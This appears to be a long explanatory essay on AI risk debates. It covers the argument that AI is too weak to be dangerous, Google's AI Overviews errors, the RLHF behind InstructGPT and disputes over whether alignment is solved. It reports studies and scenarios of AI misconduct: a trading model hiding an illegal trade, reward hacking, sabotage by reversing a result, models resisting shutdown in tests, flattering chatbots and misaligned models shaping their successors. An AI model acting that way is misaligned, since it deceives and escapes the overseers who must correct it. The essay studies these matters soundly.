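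LeCun's cat comparison was about parts missing from the design. A chatbot that never stated a falsehood would still lack them, so the comparison is not an argument from chatbot mistakes. He came closer to arguing from failures in a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. He said it was hard enough to get the best AI system to run for an hour without crashing, so such systems were not about to take over the world, "at least not anytime soon".

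Most of what LeCun said in that interview was about engineering. He compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe, which took enormous effort but worked, and said that nobody could have done it in 1930, before turbojets existed. He expected people to build more intelligent machines step by step and give them no desire to dominate. He even said that chatbots like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling alone brought them to human-level intelligence, but he did not expect that to happen, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. LeCun therefore argued that AI was still too weak to be dangerous, and relied on future engineers to prevent danger later.

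He gave the interview before the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its ability to recover. *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) records that LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not. Their opponents were Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who, like LeCun, has a Turing Award.

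Mitchell's case depended more heavily on AI being weak. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, understood LeCun to accept that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, and Mitchell to say that AI would remain below human level for a long time. Mitchell told The Hub that people learn about the world by having bodies and acting on things from infancy. Much of this knowledge is never written down, so a model that learns only from text will miss it. She also said that AI systems have no desires or agency of their own.

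Mitchell thought the press exaggerated what AI could do. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 had no access to the web. A person had typed everything in, prompted the model at each stage and suggested using a worker from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. She objected that the evidence for a dangerous ability was poor, which is a better argument than pointing to a failure at an unrelated task.

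During the debate, according to Video Highlight's summary, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell attacked the idea that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect but lack common sense. Such a machine might try to fix climate change without understanding that people wanted to survive the solution. Mitchell held that intelligence includes understanding why someone makes a request. A reader who commented on von Wendt's account answered that a superintelligent AI would understand what people wanted but might not care. Mitchell's point is a good reply to stories in which an AI misunderstands its instructions, but a system with a wrong aim need not misunderstand anything. Her only answer to that possibility was her other claim, that these machines do not want anything.

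The share of the audience who agreed that AI research poses an existential threat fell only slightly, from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the three-point difference may mean nothing.

### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared absurd answers. The most famous recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* attributed the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, a discussion site that Google was paying for its content.

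Another AI Overview, responding to a question about how many rocks to eat, said that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend at least one small rock a day. It suggested hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported that the text came from a site called ResFrac, which had copied the article from the satirical website The Onion.

Other errors came from misreading accurate pages. *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (Morris, 2024) describes an answer in which Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2005. The university had published a list of alumni who shared their names with presidents, and Google's system had missed that detail.

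Google first responded that the examples came from very uncommon queries and did not represent most people's experience. Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue* objected that looking up advice on pizza sauce is not uncommon. In a later blog post, *AI Overviews*, Google wrote that the feature does not generally hallucinate, because it only shows information backed by top search results. When it goes wrong, Google said, it has usually misread the query or the language of a web page, or found little good information. According to the post, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire.

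Google also said that many of the shared screenshots were fakes, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It made more than a dozen changes to the system, such as limiting satire and forum posts and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. In June, Fortune (2024) cited a report from The Verge that the glue advice was still appearing, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original incident.

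The glue and rock answers were factual errors but not hallucinations, because the system was repeating content that people had invented. The answers are good evidence that the system could not reliably tell jokes from advice. But they are weak evidence about the limits of AI in general, because Google had customised the model to summarise search results, and users were picking out the worst of a huge number of answers, sometimes after typing odd questions hoping to provoke a mistake.

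Many commentators drew conclusions about the product. 404 Media called the glue answer an indictment of Google's "intelligence". Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, described gullibility as a fundamental trait of all language models, but the threat he identified was to Google's reputation. Harry McCracken, in Fast Company's *Google AI’s hilariously bad answers aren’t the big problem*, worried more about subtle errors than absurd ones, because nobody jokes about subtle errors and so readers may believe them. His example was an AI Overview that credited Dr. Seuss with a book that was actually a magazine story. These criticisms are compatible with believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so these writers should not be counted among those who think AI is too weak to be dangerous.

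In 2024, Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos made a pizza with glue in the sauce and ate a piece of it. At the end of 2025, she admitted in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (Notopoulos, 2025) that she now often used AI Overviews in place of ordinary search. That April, the feature would still explain the meaning of any invented saying, including her own "you can't fit a duck in a pencil". When she later tried "you can't tell a yak not to dance", it answered that this was not an established idiom and offered possible interpretations.

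Notopoulos conceded that a product had become useful, not that AI had become powerful or dangerous. Some of the improvement may have come from Google's restrictions on which sources the system used and which questions it answered, rather than from a more capable model. But anyone who took the glue pizza as evidence of a lasting weakness would have had to reconsider within two years.

### The reaction to GPT-5

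When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Keegan (2025) reported in *GPT-5* that by the next day users had caught it failing to count the letter B in "blueberry". When asked which US states have an R in their names, it included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Keegan contrasted these failures with the model's high scores in mathematics and coding. He suggested that those fields have strict rules and consistent training examples, whereas counting letters requires a skill the model does not really have. His complaint was about a product OpenAI was selling to hospitals, law firms and government agencies.

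Others cited the errors as evidence against forecasts of fast progress. Altman had written in January that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Quartz called this premature because the company's model could not label Oregon on a map. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, listed further failures at chess and at labelling the parts of a bicycle. He concluded that "AGI in 2027" had been marketing and that making models larger would not produce AGI, but he did not conclude that AI was safe.

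Someone who expects catastrophe by 2030 because they expect AGI in 2027 should become less confident on learning that AGI is further away. But a later date leaves open whether AGI would be dangerous when it came. Chatbot errors are also limited evidence about the date. Charlie Meyer, a blogger who confirmed the blueberry error himself, wrote in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning* that it would be "stupid" to pick out one such failure and declare that AGI is never coming, although such a failure "leads to doubts".

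The nearest thing to a statement about danger was the headline of The Week's *GPT-5*, "Not quite ready to take over the world". The article was a round-up of commentary on investors, hype and users who missed the older model's warmth, and it did not argue that AI could not become dangerous. An opinion article published by Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, drew the opposite lesson from the launch. It argued that if OpenAI really was close to AGI, its inability to manage a product launch was alarming, because the same failures of governance could then be catastrophic.

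### Weakness now and danger later

People who warn about AI often agree that the systems of their day are weak. Bengio told The Hub in 2023 that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He thought it lacked System 2, a term from psychology for slow, deliberate reasoning. He said researchers might supply what was missing in a few years or in decades, and that he would worry even if he knew it would take 20 years, because societies respond slowly, as they have to climate change.

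LeCun answered that AI will not become powerful by surprise, because people will have to build it deliberately, can test each version before making a smarter one, and will not build it if they cannot make it safe. In the debate, he imagined starting with a system about as smart as a mouse and checking that it behaved properly before going further, according to Video Highlight. Tegmark objected that gradual refinement works for less powerful technologies, but that superhuman intelligence may be too powerful for developers to learn from their mistakes. LeCun may be right about the engineering, but his answer no longer depends on AI being weak, and AI's current weakness will not reassure someone who doubts that companies would stop at the right moment.

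Mitchell replied that nobody can say what AI will be like in 500 years, and that claims about existential threats should rest on scientific evidence, not speculation. This is reasonable, but by the same standard, the weakness of today's systems is not enough by itself to support a claim about systems several decades away. Marcus had a more specific reason to expect weakness to persist. In 1998, he showed experimentally that neural networks could not reliably extend general rules beyond the range of their training examples. He cited a new study from Arizona State University as finding the same fault in the step-by-step reasoning of modern language models. If he is right, the blueberry error is part of a pattern that has continued through nearly three decades of improvements.

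Events since then suggest that a model can remain poor at some tasks while becoming very good at others. In June 2026, Keegan reported that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners after warning that it could rapidly discover thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. This is a company's account of its own product, and finding vulnerabilities is only part of what a catastrophe might require. But if the account is accurate, a chatbot's miscount of the Bs in "blueberry" was a poor guide to what another company's model could do less than a year later.

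### Reliability as the last missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that unreliability holds AI back, but argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that reliability might be the last thing missing. If a system already has the other abilities it needs, one clever idea that makes it reliable could push it over a critical threshold.

In the imaginary 500-step plan, a system that is 99% reliable at each step completes the plan about 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it completes the plan about 61% of the time. Someone watching it perform single steps might barely notice the improvement, because it was already right nearly every time. The compounding of errors makes the reassuring argument strong, but it also means that a small gain in reliability could quickly remove the reassurance.

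Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that this will happen. Hallucinations might hold AI back for years. They observe that a solution would be lucrative and many people are looking for one, so somebody might find it soon. But people have already been looking for several years, which could mean the problem is unusually hard.

LeCun and Marcus respond that AI lacks more than reliability. LeCun's list of what a cat has and an AI lacks includes memory, planning and a model of the physical world, and fixing a system's hallucinations would not supply them. Marcus calls the failure to generalise "principled", meaning that it follows from how language models work. He acknowledged that OpenAI had already corrected some problems with counting letters, but held that GPT-5 still failed in the same kinds of ways as earlier models, including at chess, reasoning and vision.

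The disagreement is about whether simple mistakes are a separate fault in an otherwise capable system or a symptom of missing abilities. Fixing a separate fault could bring a sudden jump in capability, while supplying missing abilities would require a new design, which might take much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares say the answer hardly matters to their argument, because they expect someone to build more reliable AI eventually, whether from language models or something different. They share some ground here with their critics Marcus and LeCun, who are both trying to make AI stronger and so could not consistently say that it will always be too weak to be dangerous. Marcus wants researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world, as the route to "a genuine shot at AGI". LeCun told The Hub that he had a design of his own for systems that could reason and plan,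 though nobody had built it yet.

### Systems that are weak and harmful

A system does not have to be capable to hurt someone. One of the AI Overviews that Morris collected told people bitten by a rattlesnake to do exactly what they should not do, according to the user who posted it. An answer like this does harm only because the system is wrong and the reader trusts it, so a more capable system would have been safer.

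Mitchell accepts that AI does harm. She told The Hub that it could magnify disinformation and bias and might disrupt economies, but that none of this amounts to an existential threat. She said that societies are fragile in some ways, but that their institutions and technologies also help protect them against a sudden shock. She considered people using AI as a weapon the only plausible route to disaster, but doubted that AI would give them a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity.

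Critics can call AI both weak and harmful without contradicting themselves. "Too weak to be dangerous" refers to a system's ability to plan and carry out a catastrophe against human resistance. The harms Mitchell describes need no such plan. A model that writes fluent text can help someone flood a social network with lies even if it cannot count letters, and a biased model can treat people unfairly in thousands of separate decisions without understanding any of them. A critic would contradict herself only if she said that AI is too weak to do *any* harm, which Mitchell does not say.

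A firm line between ordinary harm and catastrophe is harder to draw, because the size of an accident depends partly on what people have connected the system to. The same kind of error that spoils a pizza could black out a city if the system were running the power grid. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell argued in the debate that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked basic aspects of intelligence. That is sound advice, but it only offers protection if people follow it. LeCun similarly argues that companies have no incentive to build dangerous machines because people will not want them. His argument is most convincing when a product's faults are as obvious as glue on a pizza. It is less convincing for the subtle errors that worried McCracken, which customers may not discover until they rely on the system.

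## The view that human feedback has solved alignment

People who think that human feedback has solved alignment start from what chatbots get right. GPT-3 did not reliably follow instructions in 2020, but within three years people could ask ChatGPT for a summary or a poem and expect to get one. Human feedback caused much of this change. It is harder to show that human feedback also gave the models the right aims, and the OpenAI researchers who applied it to GPT-3 did not claim that it had.

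### What InstructGPT showed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three stages of training to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how well they spotted harmful text.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
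2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, to train the preference model. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The researchers trained the language model towards higher scores on about 31,000 prompts, with no person rating the answers.

If the preference model gives two answers scores of *a* and *b*, it estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first as 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. In the last stage of training, the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score if the language model moved too far from the version that imitated the contractors. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce answers that the preference model scores highly but people would not like. The researchers therefore designed the training on the assumption that predicted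 approval can differ from real approval.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to the source text, the rate of invented content fell from 41% to 21%. Training the largest model this way took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

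A preference score of this kind mixes a model's ability with its aims, as do some later safety benchmarks. Raters may choose an answer because the model understood the question better or because it was trying harder to help. The models they prefer are also not always more accurate. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model that raters liked so much did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

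Ouyang and colleagues used "aligned" in the broad sense. They wanted models to act as users intended, and they tested for this with Askell and colleagues' criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To measure honesty, they would have had to compare a model's statements with its beliefs. They had no way to find out what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true. This was a sensible substitute, but it meant the experiment did not test for alignment in the narrow sense.

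Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults may have come from the feedback itself. When the researchers asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. They suspected that it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers blamed this on a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

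InstructGPT would also follow most harmful instructions. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. They called this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, though a model that writes abuse on request is aligned with its user in the narrow sense of doing what the user wants. They also noted that the training aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the raters and the researchers themselves. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

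One finding supports the claim that good behaviour carries over to new conditions. Almost all the training prompts were in English and few involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about a program. The model had learned something more general than the examples it was trained on. But people could still check its answers in French and about code. The claim that human feedback has solved alignment would need evidence that the model also behaves well when people cannot check its answers.

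### How much of this is RLHF

Christiano, who worked on InstructGPT, has played down how much reinforcement learning contributed. In a discussion of ChatGPT's impact, he wrote that in comparisons he had seen, RLHF gave real but modest gains over training on good examples alone. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar impact if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues instead. Another participant disagreed, citing Bing's Sydney as an apparent example of what happened when a company left RLHF out. If Christiano is right, much of the credit belongs to better underlying models and to training on good examples.

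Both admirers and critics of RLHF may also be wrong about its purpose. A commenter on *RLHF is the worst possible thing* doubted that Christiano and others meant it to give AI the right values, and thought it was more useful for getting practical work out of models in the meantime. Ouyang and colleagues described it as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can align them by itself.

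AI companies now use much more than human ratings to train their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written "constitution", a statement of principles, and AI models can do much of the judging. Developers also write or generate examples of good behavior for a model to imitate. In public debate, "RLHF" often refers to all of these methods, so a criticism of the 2022 technique does not necessarily refute the claim that current training works.

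### Who says that alignment is solved

Critics of the claim that alignment is solved state it more bluntly than most optimists about alignment do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes growing confidence among researchers but quotes no one who calls the problem solved. Jan Leike, another InstructGPT author who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, titled a post *Alignment is not solved* and added in the subtitle that it increasingly looks solvable.

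A post on the Alignment Forum, *The best way to align an LLM*, comes closer to an outright claim. Its author suggested that "inner alignment may now be basically a solved problem". Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its developers chose, rather than the problem of choosing the right objective, so the claim is about the system's aims. But the author described the suggestion as bold and meant it to encourage people to read some new papers. The suggestion also concerned methods other than RLHF. One trained a model to label passages of text as good or bad behaviour, so that developers could steer it towards the good. Another added better conduct or moral commentary to bad examples in the training text.

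Others claim progress on alignment but don't call it solved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that people can now convey their intentions and values to a computer, which they could not do ten years earlier, but warns against confusing a tractable problem with a solved one. *How hard a problem is alignment?* offers a guess that the work was about 10% to 20% done.

The popular version of the argument appears in a 2025 discussion of *Alignment is not that hard*. One comment warned that a model's answers can show perfect understanding of human values while the model internally pursues something else. Another participant challenged readers to find a moral question that GPT handled in an unbalanced way, and asked whether "more and better RLHF" would not fix any that turned up. This moves from the broad sense of alignment to the narrow one, because raters approve of balanced answers,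 while the warning was about the model's aims. The reply was that the worry concerned inner alignment, and that a failure of inner alignment is a different problem from a failure of outer alignment, which resembles a genie misinterpreting a wish.

A more careful argument about GPT-4 appeared on LessWrong. Its author recalled thinking in 2019 that elaborate new methods might be needed to get a system as capable as GPT-4 to do what people meant rather than just what they literally asked, avoid harmful side effects, and respond sensibly to moral dilemmas. The author wrote that simple RLHF with a cautious supervisor had turned out to be enough. The author used the broad sense of alignment and did not claim that RLHF would work for superintelligence, but argued that the point where it stops working matters a great deal, because if it still works somewhat beyond human ability, people could build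 aligned systems as capable as themselves and use them to help align the next ones.

Another participant was not persuaded, because GPT-4 had behaved as he expected. He thought RLHF would fail for systems that understood their own situation and pursued goals over long periods. In his view, such systems would be too capable to make a bad chatbot's mistakes, such as taking requests too literally, so their failure would look different. The two agreed about GPT-4's behaviour but disagreed about whether a theory that predicts good behaviour from both safe and dangerous systems should lose credit when good behaviour appears. It should lose some credit if its supporters had expected trouble by this stage, but not if they had expected it only later.

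### Values learned from text

The best argument for optimism is that a system that learns from enough data might pick up human values along the way, even without ratings. John Wentworth explored this possibility in *Alignment By Default* in August 2020, before chatbots of this kind existed. He thought it could plausibly lead to aligned AI without any special effort, but put the chance at only about 10%.

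The idea has become much more popular since then. Transformer reports that Bengio, LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about kindness or keeping promises. Language models, by contrast, learn from human writing, which often discusses what people value.

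Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, made this case in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025). He left his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He claimed that "intent-alignment is basically happening", explicitly using the narrow sense of alignment. He argued that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, that a little further training pushes them towards the good, and that existing tools will probably be enough. He was "fairly convinced" of this.

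Garriga-Alonso reviewed several kinds of evidence that others had taken as signs of bad aims. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader under pressure to make money bought shares after receiving an illegal tip, then covered this up. He thought the model had correctly guessed what its managers wanted, since they had hinted heavily while leaving themselves room to deny it. The rate of such conduct fell almost to zero when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when they strongly encouraged it, so the model was evidently sensitive to what it was told. But his reading also implies that the managers wanted their own employee to lie to them, and a few hints are weak evidence for that.

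He also cited an experiment that trained a model against a lie detector, a simple program that reads the model's internal activations. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. Reinforcement learning had produced far less reward hacking than he expected, and he noted that models often admit to it when asked. He argued that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, confuse it about how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness rather than turning it evil. His most important evidence was the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. He thought they were not yet clever enough to hide a plot there, and nobody had seen one scheming to take over the world.

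This evidence bears on aims much more directly than a list of polite answers does, but it is about the systems of 2025. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, debated Garriga-Alonso and agreed that current models were quite well aligned. He was less sure that written reasoning would keep revealing problems, because a model can sabotage an experiment by simply reversing the sign of a result, and it may not need to write that down. Another researcher replied that a model would be much less dangerous if it were limited to sabotage it could plan without writing, though it could still do some harm.

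An AI could also understand human values without acting on them. A comment on *Alignment is not that hard* made this point about human morality, and added that the pessimistic arguments its writer had come across did not rely on AI misunderstanding what people want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a related worry that training leaves a model with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. These might look like human values in ordinary conditions but lead to terrible outcomes when the model became more powerful or met something unfamiliar.

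Garriga-Alonso's answer is that models acquire human motives themselves from text, not only knowledge about them. Leike's experience at Anthropic gives this some support. He found that simple changes to training were very effective at making models behave better, as one would expect if the models had already learned what good behaviour was. But he added in a footnote that it would also be easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. Pretraining seems to teach a model to imitate both good and bad characters, and text alone does not ensure that the model will behave like a good one.

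### Whether developers can keep trying

Garriga-Alonso's other main argument is that developers do not have to get alignment right the first time. Transformer quotes him as writing that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly become so much more powerful than everything else that nobody can stop it, because building one takes enormous capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. In his view, developers can therefore learn from a bad model, just as engineers learn from a fallen bridge.

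Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. In *AGI ruin*, he argues that people will have to rely on imperfect methods "on the first critical try". As an example, he describes how researchers spent decades using a complicated mathematical function in neural networks that passed on the training signal poorly, before discovering that a very simple one worked much better. He thinks people might manage to solve alignment given a hundred years, but he fears that the simple solutions will come too late.

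Hubinger's version of this fear does not require a sudden leap in power. A misaligned model that could not take over the world might still help design its successor, and could try to align that successor with itself. Repeated attempts at alignment help only if people notice when one has failed. Garriga-Alonso expects an aligned model to supervise one that is only slightly smarter, which can then supervise the next. This may work, but the chance that something has gone wrong grows with each generation. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing on the right aims, and nobody repaired a failure, the chance of those aims lasting ten generations would be about 82%. Whether that figure is too pessimistic depends on how well people can detect and correct failures.

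Leike tried to measure how well correction was working. Anthropic uses one AI to put a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent only by harming people, and another AI to judge what the model does. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May. After Anthropic added training material aimed at one kind of misbehaviour by agents, the rate of that misbehaviour in tests fell essentially to zero. Leike thought the measure was very imperfect but the best available, and that models' ability to recognise tests explained only a small part of the improvement.

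These tests measure behaviour, so they primarily show an improvement in alignment in the broad sense. They are better evidence of the model's aims than InstructGPT's preference scores are, because the model has both a reason and the ability to misbehave. Even so, success in tests does not establish what agents will do elsewhere, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported recent examples of agents acting "autonomously and maliciously".

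### Access to the inside of a model

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a different reason for confidence in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They called AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. Nobody has this kind of access to another person's brain. Developers can also return a model to an earlier state, repeat an experiment exactly, and test its behaviour in millions of situations.

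Belrose and Pope argued that this access makes secret plots unlikely to survive training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes their reasoning that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this". Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its performance in training. A plot uses parts of the network that could be doing something useful, so they expected gradient descent to remove it. *Some quick thoughts* responds that developers do not know how to specify a safe objective, and that the system they get may pursue something that merely correlated with the objective during training. Gradient descent removes a plot only if the plot worsens performance in training, and a very small effect might not be enough.

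Soares accepted that access to the numbers was a reason for hope, but wrote in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap" between having them and understanding them. He thought the slow pace of research into what they mean undermined that hope. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that even if the optimists are right that control has an easy technical solution, competition and coordination failures could still lead to an AI takeover.

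Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that the argument did not depend on future AI resembling a language model, as long as developers could align it by adjusting its internals directly. The argument does not depend on the broad sense of alignment either, because developers would have the same white-box access to a model that constantly made factual errors. It does need evidence that developers will find and remove wrong aims, since having the means to remove them is only part of doing so.

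### Work that people cannot judge

The most widely accepted limit on human feedback is that raters can reward only what they recognise as good. A rater who is not an engineer can judge two bridge designs only by which one looks sounder. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make. If a model's most advanced work were beyond the expertise of every available rater, nobody would be qualified to evaluate it.

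Human raters may reward errors that they miss, and they cannot tell from good work alone whether a model is trying to help them or only to win their approval. Researchers who work on "scalable oversight" try to help people judge work they could not reliably assess alone, for instance by having AI models point out flaws in each other's work.

Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people have not really faced the difficulty of overseeing models whose actions they cannot understand yet. People want AI help reading some records of what a model did, but only because the records are so long. Leike agreed that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode". Both were describing the models of late 2025, and their argument describes the present less well as models overtake the people checking them in more fields. That would make the difficulty more urgent, since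 current methods succeeded under easy conditions that would be ending.

Leike thought that instead of solving alignment for superintelligence directly, people could build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they still understand it, and let it find the rest of the solution. He admitted that in 2025 his team had made little progress on tasks that are both hard to do and hard to grade, and research may be full of such tasks. One reader of his post argued that human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they make different ones, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to share blind spots.

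David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is more hopeful about using AI to supervise AI. In January 2026, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer, current models had turned out more aligned than he expected. His estimate is about extinction, so it does not depend on treating a chatbot's politeness as alignment. But an estimate of even 5% is far from a claim that the problem is solved.

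Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, a figure similar to Dalrymple's, if governments had the will to coordinate and developers invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple's figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so the two disagree about how much work remains. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

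## The case for separating mistakes from wrong aims, and the case against

Some researchers want people to use one word for mistakes and another for wrong aims, which would remove much of the confusion in these public arguments. Others object that the separation would lead people to overlook real harms, or that nobody can tell whether a given error is a mistake or the result of a wrong aim.

### Why separate them

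Mistakes and wrong aims need different fixes. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a guest that the pool opens at seven, when it opens at nine. If the hotel gave the chatbot last year's timetable, supplying this year's will correct the answer. But suppose the developers trained the chatbot on guests' ratings, and guests gave higher ratings to the answers they were hoping for. The chatbot might then say seven to anyone who mentions an early swim, even when it has the right timetable, and the developers would have to change the training.

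Christiano made the same distinction in a LessWrong discussion, *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. He wrote that teaching GPT to understand instructions better improves its capability, whereas training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. In practice, fixes for the two problems overlap. Training a model to admit ignorance may stop it from inventing a fact it lacks, provided it has some signal that the fact is missing, but this doesn't teach it the fact.

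Separators also expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, but they expect some wrong aims to get worse. A more capable hotel chatbot would misread fewer timetables. If it had learned to seek good ratings, it would also be better at working out what each guest hoped to hear, and its false answers would be harder to spot. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment that partly supports this. As researchers optimised a system harder for a stand-in goal, its results on the real goal first improved and then got worse. But the experiment varied how hard the researchers optimised, not how capable the system was. As Dung pointed out, a more capable model might also learn more accurately from its raters, so separators can claim only a tendency.

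Advocates of separating mistakes from wrong aims also complain that nobody can test a claim about misalignment if the word covers both. Suppose someone predicts that next year's chatbots will be misaligned. If every error counts, a single wrong opening time confirms the prediction, and since no chatbot is free of errors, no result could refute it. A result could refute a narrower prediction, such as that a hotel chatbot will give the wrong time even when it has the right timetable, and will do so more often when a guest has revealed a preference.

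People want this separation for different reasons. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* lists several confusions about alignment and warns that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. One is treating a tool that behaves as intended as if it were an agent that people could safely put in charge. A reader of Ozy Brennan's essay on incompetence had the opposite concern. This reader objected to using one word both for an AI that makes things up to pass tests and for an AI that plots to take over the world, because they had seen plenty of evidence of the first and essentially none of the second. But that distinction separates small failures from large ones rather than mistakes from wrong aims, since making things up to pass a test may already come from a wrong aim, though a modest one.

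### "Notkilleveryoneism" and other new words

Some people worried about extinction have tried a new word, "notkilleveryoneism". A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023), which Yudkowsky co-founded, called its subject a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Christiano called the word an amusing proposal and was sympathetic to using it for work on reducing the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone.

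In an interview about the word "safety", Yudkowsky said he wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because he thought it wiser to think about different problems differently (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). He also suspected that researchers on AI bias were broadening the vocabulary to end efforts to prevent human extinction.

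The term "notkilleveryoneism" keeps biased loans and wrong dates out of a discussion of extinction, but it sorts failures by severity, while mistakes and wrong aims differ in cause. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users has a wrong aim but won't kill anyone. If an AI wiped out humanity through a miscalculation, that would be a mistake, and preventing it would surely be part of not killing everyone. Christiano's word "deliberately" specifies the cause, which the new term leaves out.

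The word "notkilleveryoneism" has met resistance for other reasons. The Alignment Forum lists a post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". *Response to nostalgebraist* defended the pitch behind the word, arguing that it does not depend on longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. A reader replied that people should avoid such language unless they are confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. An AI might take power and leave many people alive. The defender accepted the point and said he did not use the word himself.

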